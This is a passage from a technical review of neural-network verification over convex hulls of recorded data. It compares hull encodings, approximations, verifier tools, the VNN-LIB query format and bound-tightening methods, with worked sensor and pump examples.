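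The direct method tests each record against all the others, which takes N linear programs. This takes polynomial time, although Barbiero and colleagues call finding the corners NP-hard. Fukuda warns that the method can still become slow beyond about 1,000 points and recommends an algorithm by Clarkson, which tests each record only against the corners found so far. If the record lies in their hull, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise the test gives a separating direction, and the record furthest in that direction is a new corner. Each linear program therefore has at most as many weights as the hull has corners. In Fukuda's initial tests, the speed-up was huge when most points were interior.

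Removing records that are not corners of the hull helps most when there are many records and few inputs. Barbiero and colleagues observe that when the inputs outnumber the records, a new point almost never falls in the hull of the existing ones. By the same reasoning, nearly every record is a corner in that case, so there is little to remove.

### Inner approximations

An analyst can keep only some of the hull's corners, which gives an inner approximation, a region that lies entirely inside the hull. Any counterexample in this region is also a counterexample in the hull, but a proof for the region leaves part of the hull unverified, possibly including some of the records.

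If the analyst drops the record (1, 2) from the pump data, the remaining hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 4), and its area is 2 instead of 4. The function max(0, x₂ − x₁) is zero throughout the triangle, so a verifier could prove that it is zero there. At the dropped record, the function is 1. The proof is correct for the triangle but does not cover this record, which is an input that the pump has produced.

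Methods for choosing the corners differ mainly in how their running time grows. Sartipizadeh and Vincent (2016), in *Computing the Approximate Convex Hull in High Dimensions*, choose them greedily in time of order K^(3/2)·N²·log(K/ε₀), where N is the number of records, K is close to the number of corners kept, and ε₀ is an accuracy parameter. The time does not depend on the number of inputs, but it quadruples when the number of records doubles. *Approximate Convex Hulls* looks for corners where the hull bends sharply, and in one example its method reduced about 2,000 corners to about 200. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues also tried a hull with fewer corners, but it contained too few of their sentences to be useful.

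*Sparse Approximation via Generating Point Sets* (2015) gives a greedy algorithm that also measures how far the full hull extends beyond the smaller one. It starts with any record and repeatedly adds the record furthest from the hull of those already chosen, until the furthest record's distance, r, is small enough. Every point of the full hull is then within r of the smaller hull. Distance to a convex set is a convex function, so it is largest at a corner of the full hull, and every corner is a record.

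The distance r can be used to extend a bound proved over the smaller hull to the full hull. If the network's output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves, its value anywhere in the full hull exceeds its maximum over the smaller hull by at most L·r. In the pump example, r is the distance from (1, 2) to the triangle, which is 1/√2, and L is √2. The function is zero on the triangle, so it is at most 1 on the full hull, and it equals 1 at (1, 2). For a large network, the best available L is often much too high, so the bound may be too loose to use.

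### Outer approximations

An outer approximation contains the whole hull and some extra space. A property proved over the approximation holds for every record and every average of records. A failed proof is less informative, because the counterexample may lie in the extra space.

The template polytope is the simplest example. For m directions, the analyst computes h(c) for each, which takes m·N·d multiplications in total. With 1,000 directions, 100,000 records and 100 inputs, this is 10¹⁰ multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. The result is a facet description with 1,000 inequalities, however many facets the hull has. Another option is to compute the hull of only a few inputs and bound the others with intervals.

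In high dimensions, a close fit everywhere requires impractically many directions. Suppose the data fill a ball of radius 1, and the enclosing polytope may extend no further than 1.1 from the centre. Each side can then cover only the part of the sphere within about 25 degrees of its direction, so covering the whole sphere takes more than 5,000 sides in ten dimensions and more than 10³⁷ in 100.

*Approximating Convex Hulls via Range Queries* (2026) finds a similar limit for algorithms that can access the data only by querying whether a given box contains any records. With q queries in d dimensions, the error of the best outer approximation falls only as q^(−1/(d−1)). Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many queries in three dimensions and 512 times as many in ten.

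Usually, however, a verification query needs a close fit only in the directions that affect the property, and failed proofs can help identify them. When the verifier returns a counterexample, the analyst runs the membership program on it. If the point is in the hull, the counterexample stands. If not, the program supplies a separating direction c, and the inequality c·x ≤ h(c) removes the point without removing any of the hull. For the pump, the counterexample (4, 0) gives the direction (1, −2) and the inequality x₁ ≤ 2x₂, which defines one of the hull's sides. The analyst then runs the verifier again on the smaller region. Each round takes one linear program, N·d multiplications and another verification run, and a difficult property may need many rounds.

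### Learning the boundary with a neural network

*DeepHull* (Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk, 2022) also approximates the hull, by training a network f to be negative on the data and positive elsewhere. The network has piecewise-linear activation functions and only non-negative weights after the first layer. These restrictions make f convex, so the points where f is at most zero form a polytope. A second network generates points near the current boundary for f to exclude, and a parameter sets how tightly the boundary fits the data.

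Balestriero and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 random points from a normal distribution and used 500,000 test points to compare the learned region with the exact hull. In three dimensions, 92% of the learned region lay in the hull, and the learned region contained 92% of the hull. Both figures fell to about 78% in seven dimensions. Training time stayed nearly constant up to nine dimensions, while Qhull's running time grew almost exponentially.

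The learned region is therefore neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the hull. In seven dimensions, it missed about 22% of the hull, so a proof over the region would not cover all the data. About 22% of the region also lay outside the hull, so a counterexample found in the region might not be a real one. The method has no error guarantee, and Balestriero and colleagues leave developing one to future work.

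The analyst can make the region contain the whole hull by evaluating f at every record and replacing the threshold of zero with the largest value found. This works because f is convex, so its value at a weighted average of records never exceeds its largest value at those records. The method takes N evaluations of the network, and the higher threshold may admit more points outside the hull.

A hull of N records never has more than N corners, whatever the dimension. Balestriero and colleagues motivate the method by saying that the vertex description also grows exponentially with dimension, but this is true only of some shapes, such as a box. They stopped measuring accuracy at seven dimensions because membership tests had become infeasible on their hardware. Going from seven dimensions to eight adds only one equation to the membership program. The main burden would have been the number of tests,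 since each of the 500,000 test points requires its own linear program with up to 100,000 weights.

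## What verification tools accept as an input region

Most verification methods can in principle work over a convex hull, but many released tools accept only a box. The main exceptions are tools that solve systems of constraints. With a box-only tool, an analyst can often modify the network so that a query over a box covers the intended region.

### Two encodings of a hull

A query can contain a hull in either of its two descriptions. The facet description gives the inequalities

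Ax ≤ b,

where x is the list of d inputs and each row of A and b describes one side of the hull. This adds no new variables. The vertex description adds a variable λᵢ for each record xᵢ. Its constraints are those of the membership test, with the unknown input x in place of the point q:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, Σ λᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

They are still linear, because the records are fixed numbers.

Whether inequalities or weights give the shorter encoding depends on the data. The ten-sensor region needs far fewer inequalities than weights, but the hull of 100 records in ten dimensions can need millions of inequalities and only 100 weights.

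### Constraint solvers

Marabou is the best-documented tool that accepts both encodings. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool treats verification as a search for values that satisfy a set of linear and non-linear constraints. These constraints describe the network, the input region and a violation of the property, so the property holds if no solution exists. Marabou stores limits on single variables separately from other linear constraints, but its Python and C++ interfaces accept any linear constraint.

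The interfaces also allow variables that are not inputs or outputs of the network, which are needed to represent the convex weights. Researchers have entered the whole network of Decima, a job scheduler for computing clusters, by hand in this way because its structure is hard to store in the standard file format.

Marabou divides the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active, and in each case it solves linear programs that include the input constraints. It can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, as a mixed-integer linear program in which binary variables represent the ReLU states. The hull's inequalities then become extra constraints in that program.

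A tool can accept a hull and still make poor use of it. Before and during the search, Marabou computes a range for each neuron to reduce the number of cases, and its default analysis starts from the limits on individual variables. The two-sensor network, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows what this can cost. Let u = x₁ − x₂. Over the box, u runs from −10 to 10. The usual relaxation replaces the graph of each ReLU with a triangle, whose upper edge gives

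ReLU(u) ≤ u/2 + 5 and ReLU(−u) ≤ −u/2 + 5.

Adding the two upper edges gives f ≤ 10 for every value of u, so the hull's constraint that u lies between −1 and 1 does not improve the bound. If the tool first computes the range of u over the hull, the upper edges become u/2 + ½ and −u/2 + ½, and their sum gives f ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. Case analysis also proves the property here, because f equals u when u is positive and −u when u is negative, but a large network has too many cases to rely on this alone.

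Not every tool of this type accepts linked inputs. Undated slides on the solver dlinear compare five tools and list only dlinear and Marabou as accepting "correlated inputs". They list α,β-CROWN, nnenum and "neurosat", probably NeuralSAT, as not accepting them, although NeuralSAT also builds on constraint-solving methods. The slides mention no competition after 2023, so newer versions of the tools may differ. They also rate dlinear as inefficient, so Marabou is the practical choice among the five.

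### Star sets and zonotopes

Other tools compute the set of possible outputs by passing the input region through the network one layer at a time. Three of them (nnenum, NNV and NNV's Python successor, n2v) represent the region as a star set. A star set represents a convex hull by using the records as its vectors and the convex weights as its coefficients.

Linear layers are easy to handle in this form. If x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, a layer with weights W and constants b turns x into

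Wx + b = Σ λᵢ(Wxᵢ + b),

because the weights λᵢ sum to one. The tool applies the layer to each record and leaves the conditions on the weights unchanged.

If the two sensors' records are numbered in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (9, 10), (10, 9) and (10, 10), the difference between the readings is u = λ₂ − λ₃ − λ₄ + λ₅. The exact method splits the star set in two at the first ReLU, adding the condition u ≥ 0 to one part and u ≤ 0 to the other. Solving a linear program for each part shows that f is at most 1. Approximate versions add a coefficient for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive, using the same triangle as before, instead of splitting the set. In both versions the linear programs have at least one variable per record, so large data sets slow them down unless the analyst first removes the interior points.

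Star sets can represent a hull exactly, but a tool that uses them may have no way to read one in. This seems to have been true of nnenum when the slides appeared. Support for more general regions is useful in NNV because its applications, according to Ladner and colleagues, include control systems. When a network repeatedly controls a system, the states reachable after one step form the input region for the next, and that region is usually not a box.

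PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope can only enclose most hulls, but a constrained zonotope, whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations, can represent any hull exactly. To see this, write each convex weight as λᵢ = (1 + ξᵢ)/2, so that ξᵢ runs from −1 to 1. The condition that the weights sum to one becomes

ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_N = 2 − N.

The convex hull of N records is a constrained zonotope with N coefficients and one linear equation that constrains them. Its centre is half the sum of the records, and its generators are the records divided by two.

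The 2026 competition report mentions zonotopes in its descriptions of PyRAT and CORA, but not this constrained form. PyRAT's developers extended it that year to queries that relate several inputs or networks, which they credit to its "relational" zonotopes, which track how quantities depend on one another. CORA works partly in reverse, repeatedly enclosing the inputs that could still violate the property to shrink the region it has to examine.

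### Bound propagation

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on linear bound propagation. It computes a linear function a·x + c that is never below the network's output in the input region, then maximizes that function over the region. For a box, it can do this one input at a time, taking the upper limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of the rest. For a hull of records, the maximum is the function's largest value at any record.

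The change to this step is small, but the tool must make it throughout the network because the linear function depends on the ranges of the neurons in earlier layers. If those ranges are taken from the box, they can cancel the benefit of the hull, as in the two-sensor example.

A convex hull is also less convenient to split than a box. Many tools split the input region when the first attempt at a proof fails. Halving a box gives two smaller boxes, but cutting a hull with a plane can create many new corners, and the tool must either compute them or store the cut as an extra constraint. α,β-CROWN can also split on the states of the ReLUs, which avoids cutting the input region.

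The slides list α,β-CROWN as not accepting correlated inputs. But its developers entered it in every benchmark of the 2026 competition, including some that appear to need correlated inputs, so the slides may be out of date. For smaller networks, the tool can also use mixed-integer programming, a method in which extra linear constraints are easy to add.

### Adding a layer in front of the network

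An analyst can change the network's inputs from x to the convex weights. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the records. A linear layer placed before the network f computes x = Xλ, so the combined network is

g(λ) = f(Xλ).

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the data points, and let g be the network f preceded by a linear layer that maps a vector of convex weights λ to the point Xλ. An output property holds for f over the hull exactly when it holds for g over the simplex, the set of all vectors of convex weights. The extra layer adds no ReLUs. If the first layer of f computes Wx + b, the analyst can merge the two layers into one with weights WX and bias b.

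The region is now simple, but it is not a box because the weights must sum to one. Dropping this condition and letting each weight range from 0 to 1 gives a region that contains the hull, so any property proved over it also holds on the hull. But this region is usually so large that the proof fails. With the six sensor records, setting every weight to 1 gives the input (30, 30), although neither sensor can read above 10. The difference between the readings can then range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1.

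The problem gets worse with more data, because adding records enlarges the region, even duplicates that leave the hull unchanged. If the first reading exceeds the second by 1 in 100 of the records, the difference can reach 100, ten times its maximum over the original box.

A tool that accepts linear constraints can keep the condition on the sum, but the equation causes a numerical difficulty. Computers round most fractions, so weights that should sum to one may miss it slightly, and the competition no longer accepts such inputs as counterexamples. The analyst can avoid the equation by eliminating the last weight:

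x = x_N + λ₁(x₁ − x_N) + … + λ_{N−1}(x_{N−1} − x_N).

The remaining weights must be non-negative and sum to at most one, which leaves room for rounding away from the boundary.

Extra ReLUs can also map a box exactly onto the simplex. For three records, the box has two coordinates, u and v, which vary independently between 0 and 1. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length min(u, v), |u − v| and 1 − max(u, v). These lengths are convex weights, and every set of three convex weights arises this way. One ReLU is enough to compute them, because min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v) and max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v).

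For N records, the added layers must sort N − 1 numbers and compute the gaps between them. For 100 records, sorting the 99 numbers by pairwise comparison takes more than 500 ReLUs, and bound propagation can lose precision at each one, so the construction is practical only for small sets of records.

The device works best for zonotopes and rotated boxes, because their coefficients already vary independently. The sensor hull is a zonotope with three vectors, so the layer

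x₁ = 5 + 4.5ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₂,

x₂ = 5 + 4.5ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₃

turns it exactly into a box with three inputs, each between −1 and 1. After merging the layers, the difference between the readings is 0.5ξ₂ − 0.5ξ₃, which runs from −1 to 1. Even the crudest bound propagation then proves that f is at most 2. If the analyst leaves the layers separate, that method computes a range for x₁ and another for x₂, forgets that they share ξ₁, and returns to the original box.

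For ten sensors of this kind, the modified network has eleven inputs, whereas a hull given by its corners would need 2,046 inputs. The number of inputs can also change how a tool works. In one of its parallel modes, Marabou by default divides the input ranges among processors if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise divides the problem by the states of the ReLUs.

Several competition benchmarks already place another model before the network, but that model is a neural network rather than a linear layer. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool receives a five-dimensional box, even though the pictures have up to 64 × 64 pixels. The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so its usefulness depends on how closely they resemble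 real ones.

### Moving the constraints to the output

The analyst can also keep the box and check the hull's inequalities at the output. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, uses a similar method to compare the network's output with a linear function of its inputs. Its designers considered this comparison impossible in the competition's query format, so they added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to the output, followed by a linear layer that combines them.

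For the two sensors, the modified network outputs f(x) and z = x₁ − x₂. A counterexample is an input in the box for which f(x) > 2 and z lies between −1 and 1. This query is equivalent to the query over the hull and needs only linear conditions on the outputs.

However, the tool may have to divide the box many times before the condition on z helps. Over the whole box, f can exceed 2 and z can lie between −1 and 1, so bounds on the two outputs cannot rule out either condition. In a square with sides of ½, z varies by at most 1. Either z stays outside the allowed range throughout the square, or f is at most 2. The box contains 400 such squares, which a verifier can check quickly. For ten inputs, the same subdivision would give about 10¹³ boxes, although tools usually divide the region only where they need to.

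Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, builds a similar combination automatically. It merges the network and the query into a single model whose output indicates whether an input is a counterexample. It then searches for a counterexample directly and, in parallel, tries to prove that none exists using interval bounds and input splitting. Agate finished last, and its developer attributes this partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

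### The VNN-LIB query language

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes a counterexample. If no input satisfies the whole description, the property is true. The two-sensor query can be written as follows, in the notation of version 1.0:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 10.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
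(assert (<= X_1 10.0))
(assert (<= (- X_0 X_1) 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X_1 X_0) 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the two readings, and Y_0 is the network's output. The first four assertions define the box, the next two restrict it to the hull, and the last describes a violation. The last assertion uses ≥ because some tools do not support strict inequalities. A proof therefore shows that f is always below 2 over the hull, which is true and slightly stronger than f being at most 2.

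Accounts conflict on whether version 1.0 allowed such assertions. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, state that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one. The accounts may differ because version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted different variants of the language. Many files use only a small part of the language. *TorchVNNLIB*, a program that converts them to a faster format, recognises five common patterns, which cover about 90% of the files.

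Version 2.0 came out in December 2025 with a formal grammar, and the hull's inequalities are clearly valid in it. The grammar also allows variables to be multiplied, so a query could describe an ellipsoid. If the variables have the type "real", the verifier may treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, and the result may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of the running system.

Convex weights are harder to include because every variable must belong to a declared network. Marabou's own interface lets an analyst declare λ₁ to λ_N directly, but here they must be the inputs of a network. The added layer, which computes Xλ, takes them as inputs, and version 2.0 offers a cleaner way to attach it. A query can declare this layer and the original f as separate networks and assert that the outputs of the first equal the inputs of the second. The verifier then works with the same network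 file that the system will run. Roy and colleagues criticise the older practice of merging models before verification partly because it changes that file.

Because a verifier may not support every valid query, the new standard includes named subsets of the language, called logics and theories, which developers can choose to support. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, also announced a standard command for listing a verifier's capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* automatically installs each registered verifier, runs this command and records the output, so users can search for tools by the features they need. Its documentation gives an example search for the arithmetic category POLY, presumably polynomial arithmetic, which would include the linear constraints of a hull.

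The database records which features a tool supports, but not how effectively it uses them. The two-sensor query is a useful test of this, because a tool that ignores the assertions about differences will return a false counterexample, such as (10, 0), or fail to find a proof.

*VNN-LIB Python*, the standard's Python package, provides some support for older tools by simplifying linear expressions and converting queries to the form used in earlier competitions. That form allows a region to consist of several boxes, so an analyst whose tool accepts only boxes can cover the two-sensor hull with ten boxes in a single query, or use one box for each cluster of data.

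### What the competition rewards

The annual competition gives developers little reason to support hulls. Nearly all of the 24 benchmarks in its 2026 main track limit each input separately. The clearest exception is LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a drone. Its queries use ring-shaped regions, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a function that helps to prove stability. Since V is a trained network, a query can state the ring as a condition on an output and leave the input region as a box.

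Each benchmark contributes at most 100 points to a tool's total, however many queries it contains, so supporting one unusual kind of region can affect only a small part of the score.

Four benchmarks in the extended track exist only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. Each has 50 queries, out of 3,618 in the whole competition. One tests monotonicity on ACAS Xu, which means comparing the network's outputs for two inputs, one at least as large as the other. The query relates the two inputs through linear constraints between variables, which a hull also uses, but the region does not come from data.

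The safeNLP benchmark fits its regions to data. Casadio and co-workers generated variants of sentences, encoded each variant as 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the variants of each sentence. Their 1,080 queries make up about 30% of the competition's total. They say they chose boxes because boxes require little computation and fit the data more closely than cubes. Describing a convex hull by its vertices would need only one weight per variant, so the same data could be used to compare boxes and hulls directly.

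Another benchmark, MetaRoom, shows how much information a box can discard. It tests whether an image classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves slightly along one axis or rotates about another. Each movement has a single parameter, so the possible images form a curve. The benchmark gives the verifier a box with 5,376 inputs, bounded by the smallest and largest value of each pixel along that curve. This box also contains images that combine pixels from different camera positions, which no single position could produce.

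Programming a new input format is probably less of an obstacle than it used to be. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was new code that its developers produced in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. Star sets and mixed-integer programming can represent a convex hull exactly.

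## Solver experiments: bounding a network over a convex hull

A convex hull helps a verifier only if it tightens the verifier's bounds on the network. Researchers have tested several ways to tighten these bounds, but mostly on regions that do not come from recorded data.

### Bound propagation step by step

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that a verifier can use to compute an upper bound on a network's output. The procedure starts at the output and works back to the input.

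The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, and the verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line. If a neuron's input u lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then

αu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that usually replaces the ReLU's graph, hence the name triangle relaxation. If u cannot change sign, the ReLU is already linear and the replacement causes no error.

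To compute an upper bound on the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the neurons' inputs. Each input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes that sum and repeats the process layer by layer until it has a linear bound a·x + c in terms of the network's inputs. A lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

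The lines depend on l and h, so the verifier has to find these limits first. The tightest limits that Li and colleagues describe come from running the same procedure on each neuron as if it were the output, starting with the earliest layers.

### The last step: minimising a linear function

Each run ends by minimising or maximising a·x + c over the region. For a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, a closed formula gives the minimum by choosing one limit for each input according to the sign of aᵢ. For a hull of records x₁, …, x_N, the minimum is the smallest value at any record,

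min over i of a·xᵢ + c.

Both results are exact for the linear function. Any remaining error comes from the lines that replaced the ReLUs.

With N records and d inputs, bounding one neuron takes d multiplications over the box and N·d over the hull. For a whole layer, the hull calculation is a single matrix product. With 1,000 neurons, 10,000 records and 100 inputs, that is 10⁹ multiplications, which a graphics processor does in a fraction of a second.

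The pump's warning signal, max(0, x₁ − x₂), shows why the verifier has to use the hull at every step. The signal's limit is 2. Over the box, u = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −4 to 4, so the upper line is u/2 + 2 and the bound is 4. If the verifier keeps this line and uses the hull only in the last step, the bound falls to 2.5, which is still above the limit. If it also computes the range of u over the hull, the line becomes u/2 + ½ and the bound is 1, the true maximum.

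In the two-sensor example, the last step contributes nothing, because the two upper lines add up to a constant. The whole improvement from f ≤ 10 to f ≤ 1 comes from the neurons' ranges.

Li and colleagues state that α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so an analyst would have to make these changes in its code.

### An exact relaxation for convex weights

The triangle relaxation uses the range of a neuron's input but not which records produce which values. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents a tighter relaxation for networks whose input region is a simplex. The simplex there consists of non-negative weights that sum to at most one, and convex weights take this form once the last one is eliminated. The added layer from the previous section turns any hull of records into such a region.

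Their Theorem 3.1 concerns one neuron, y = σ(w·λ + b), where λ is the vector of weights and σ is any convex activation function, such as a ReLU. The convex hull of the neuron's graph consists of the points that satisfy

y ≥ σ(w·λ + b),

y ≤ σ(b) + Σ λᵢ(σ(wᵢ + b) − σ(b)).

No convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter. For a hull of records, with the last weight restored and the neuron's weights applied to the original inputs, the upper limit becomes

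y ≤ λ₁σ(w·x₁ + b) + … + λ_Nσ(w·x_N + b).

This is the definition of a convex function, applied to the neuron and the records.

To prove the theorem, Singh and colleagues compare the maximum of an arbitrary linear function of λ and y over the graph with its maximum over the set that the inequalities describe. If the coefficient of y is positive, both maxima occur at a corner of the simplex, where the upper limit is exact. If it is negative, y equals its lower limit at the maximum, and that limit is the neuron's output. If it is zero, the function doesn't depend on y. The two maxima are equal for every linear function, so the set is the convex hull of the graph.

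For the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the sensor hull, the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5 at the input (0, 0). The theorem allows only the true value, 0, because (0, 0) is one of the records. At (5, 5), the largest output either method allows is 0.5. Every convex relaxation must allow 0.5 there because the point lies halfway between (1, 0), where the neuron outputs 1, and (9, 10), where it outputs 0.

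This difference can determine whether a proof succeeds. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds x₁, because x₂ is never negative. To prove this, a solver must show that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ is at most 0. The triangle relaxation bounds that expression above by (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2, which equals 0.5 at (0, 0), so the proof fails. Under the theorem, the bound is the expression's largest value at the six records. The values there are 0, 0, 0, −9, −9 and −10, so the bound is 0 and the proof succeeds.

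For a ReLU, the theorem improves only the upper bound on the neuron's output, so it doesn't directly help a proof that depends on the lower bound.

### Why a simplex is easier than a box

The theorem needs one upper inequality per neuron, with one term per weight. A simplex with n weights has n + 1 corners, and for any values given at those corners, exactly one linear function matches them. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, and usually no linear function matches the neuron at every corner.

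Anderson and co-workers had earlier found the exact relaxation for a neuron over a box. Singh and colleagues explain that it comes from dividing the box into simplices, each of which gives its own inequality. A square divides into two triangles, but the number of simplices grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Solvers therefore start with few inequalities and add others as they find them violated.

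The theorem applies directly only to the first layer, because later layers receive the outputs of neurons instead of convex weights. Singh and colleagues extend it to later layers by rescaling these outputs. ReLU outputs are non-negative, and their sum is a convex function of the layer's inputs, so the sum is largest at a corner of the simplex. Evaluating the layer at every corner gives this maximum, A. The method divides the layer's outputs by A and multiplies the next layer's weights by A. The network still computes the same function, but the rescaled outputs are non-negative and sum to at most one, so they also lie in a simplex.

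In the two-sensor network, the first layer's outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their sum is 0 or 1 at every record, so A = 1. This alone proves f ≤ 1, while the interval bound is 2.

The new simplex can be much larger than the set of values the layer produces. If 100 neurons all output about 1 at the same time, A is about 100, and the simplex includes a state in which one neuron outputs 100 and the others output 0. The method therefore mixes the simplex bound with the triangle's upper line, using a separate weight for each neuron. Every mixture gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent searches for the best one. Each bound takes the equivalent of two backward passes through the network, compared with one for ordinary linear bound propagation.

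### Results on images and recipes

Singh and colleagues first tested their method, Simplex Verify, on image classifiers. They tested whether it could prove that the label stays the same for every image in an ℓ₁ ball around the original, meaning every image whose absolute pixel changes sum to at most ε. They used ε = 0.35 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and mostly 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

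The table gives the percentage of test images for which each method proved the property. Active Set is a solver that uses the exponential relaxation for boxes. The last column gives the percentage that the network still classified correctly under an adversarial attack, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

| Network | Triangle relaxation | Active Set | Simplex Verify | Withstood attack |
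|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wide | 31.0 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 33.6 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 17.9 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 10.8 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide, ordinary training | 13.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 73.3 |

Simplex Verify gained 13.6 percentage points over the triangle relaxation on MNIST and up to 14.4 on CIFAR-10. The triangle relaxation ran for six rounds of optimisation and Simplex Verify for three, so that both took the same time, about 0.04 seconds per image. On two larger CIFAR-10 networks, one with 49,402 ReLUs, the gains were 10.6 and 6.4 points.

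Active Set achieved most of the same improvement, 1.5 to 2.5 points less than Simplex Verify, but took about 100 times as long. Gurobi, which solved the simplex relaxation exactly, proved only 0.6 points more on MNIST and needed 72 seconds per image. The simplex's main advantage is therefore speed. None of these methods split the problem into cases, which helps explain why so many images remained undecided.

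An ℓ₁ ball is a convex hull with known corners, each of which moves one input up or down by ε. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, the ball has 6,144 corners but 2³⁰⁷² facets. The experiment therefore shows that bound propagation can handle a hull of this size when it is described by its corners. A hull of data records would be harder, because records can differ from one another in every input, so the merged first layer would lose the sparsity it has with an ℓ₁ ball.

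The other test used Food-101, a data set of food photographs with recipes. The classifier represents a recipe by the average of its word vectors, so a text of any length gives a point in the convex hull of the vocabulary's vectors. Singh and colleagues kept the photograph fixed, allowed every mixture of the 1,000 most frequent words, and asked whether the classifier still chose the correct dish out of ten.

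On two networks trained to resist changes in the text, the proportion of proved cases rose from 17.9% to 42.2% and from 8.0% to 32.8%. On a third, it rose only from 1.2% to 1.3%, but an attack had already reduced that network's accuracy to 19.2%. The two resistant networks were right on 86.3% and 87.3% of unaltered recipes, slightly below the 87.8% for a network that used only the photographs.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a hull of data because its points are word vectors, although they represent words and not whole recipes. All the methods worked on the same region, so the gains come from a better relaxation, not from replacing a box with a hull. Singh and colleagues give no results for the box around each ℓ₁ ball, in which every pixel could change by ε at once.

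### Clipping a box with linear constraints

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on α,β-CROWN, uses a different approach. It cites the simplex method as one way to overcome the limits of the triangle relaxation, but its own method keeps the box and adds linear constraints. A hull described by its facets has exactly this form.

Relaxed clipping uses the constraints to shrink the box. For a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, it takes one input at a time, sets the others to the values in the box that make their contribution to g·x smallest, and solves the constraint for the remaining input's limit. The result is the smallest box containing the part of the old box that satisfies the constraint.

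At the start of a proof, the hull's inequalities can't shrink the data's bounding box, because every side of the box touches a record and every record satisfies the inequalities. They begin to help once the verifier splits the box. If the verifier halves the sensor box at x₁ = 5, the constraint x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 lowers the upper limit of x₂ in the left half from 10 to 6, which reduces that half's area from 50 to 30.

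Complete clipping leaves the box alone and uses the constraints in the last step of bound propagation. To bound x₁ − x₂ over the pump's box under the constraint x₁ ≤ 2x₂, it adds a non-negative multiple of the slack, β(2x₂ − x₁), to the function. This can only raise the function where the constraint holds, so the maximum over the box is still a valid upper bound:

4·max(1 − β, 0) + 4·max(2β − 1, 0).

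The bound is 4 at β = 0 and falls to 2 at β = ½, the best possible value with this constraint. Its slope changes only where a coefficient changes sign, here at ½ and 1, so the method sorts these points and picks the best. This takes O(n log n) time for n inputs.

With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. The bound is valid at every stage but may not be the tightest. Adding another of the pump's inequalities, 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 4, lowers the true maximum to 1. A single pass that starts with x₁ ≤ 2x₂ leaves the bound at 2, while a pass in the opposite order lowers it to 4/3. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with the constraint whose boundary is nearest to the centre of the box, which gives the better order here. On a hard ACAS Xu instance, sorting constraints this way improved about 4% of the bounds that clipping had tightened, usually by very little.

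An analyst who has the records can get the exact answer without multipliers by taking the largest value of x₁ − x₂ among the five pump records, which is 1. Clipping would be more useful for hulls with few facets and many corners, such as the ten-sensor region. It also suits template polytopes, for which nobody has computed corners.

### What the clipping experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on benchmarks from the annual competition. The table gives the total number of subproblems and the time for the verified instances. Relaxed clipping here also changes the order of steps, applying the constraints after each split so that both halves benefit.

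| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
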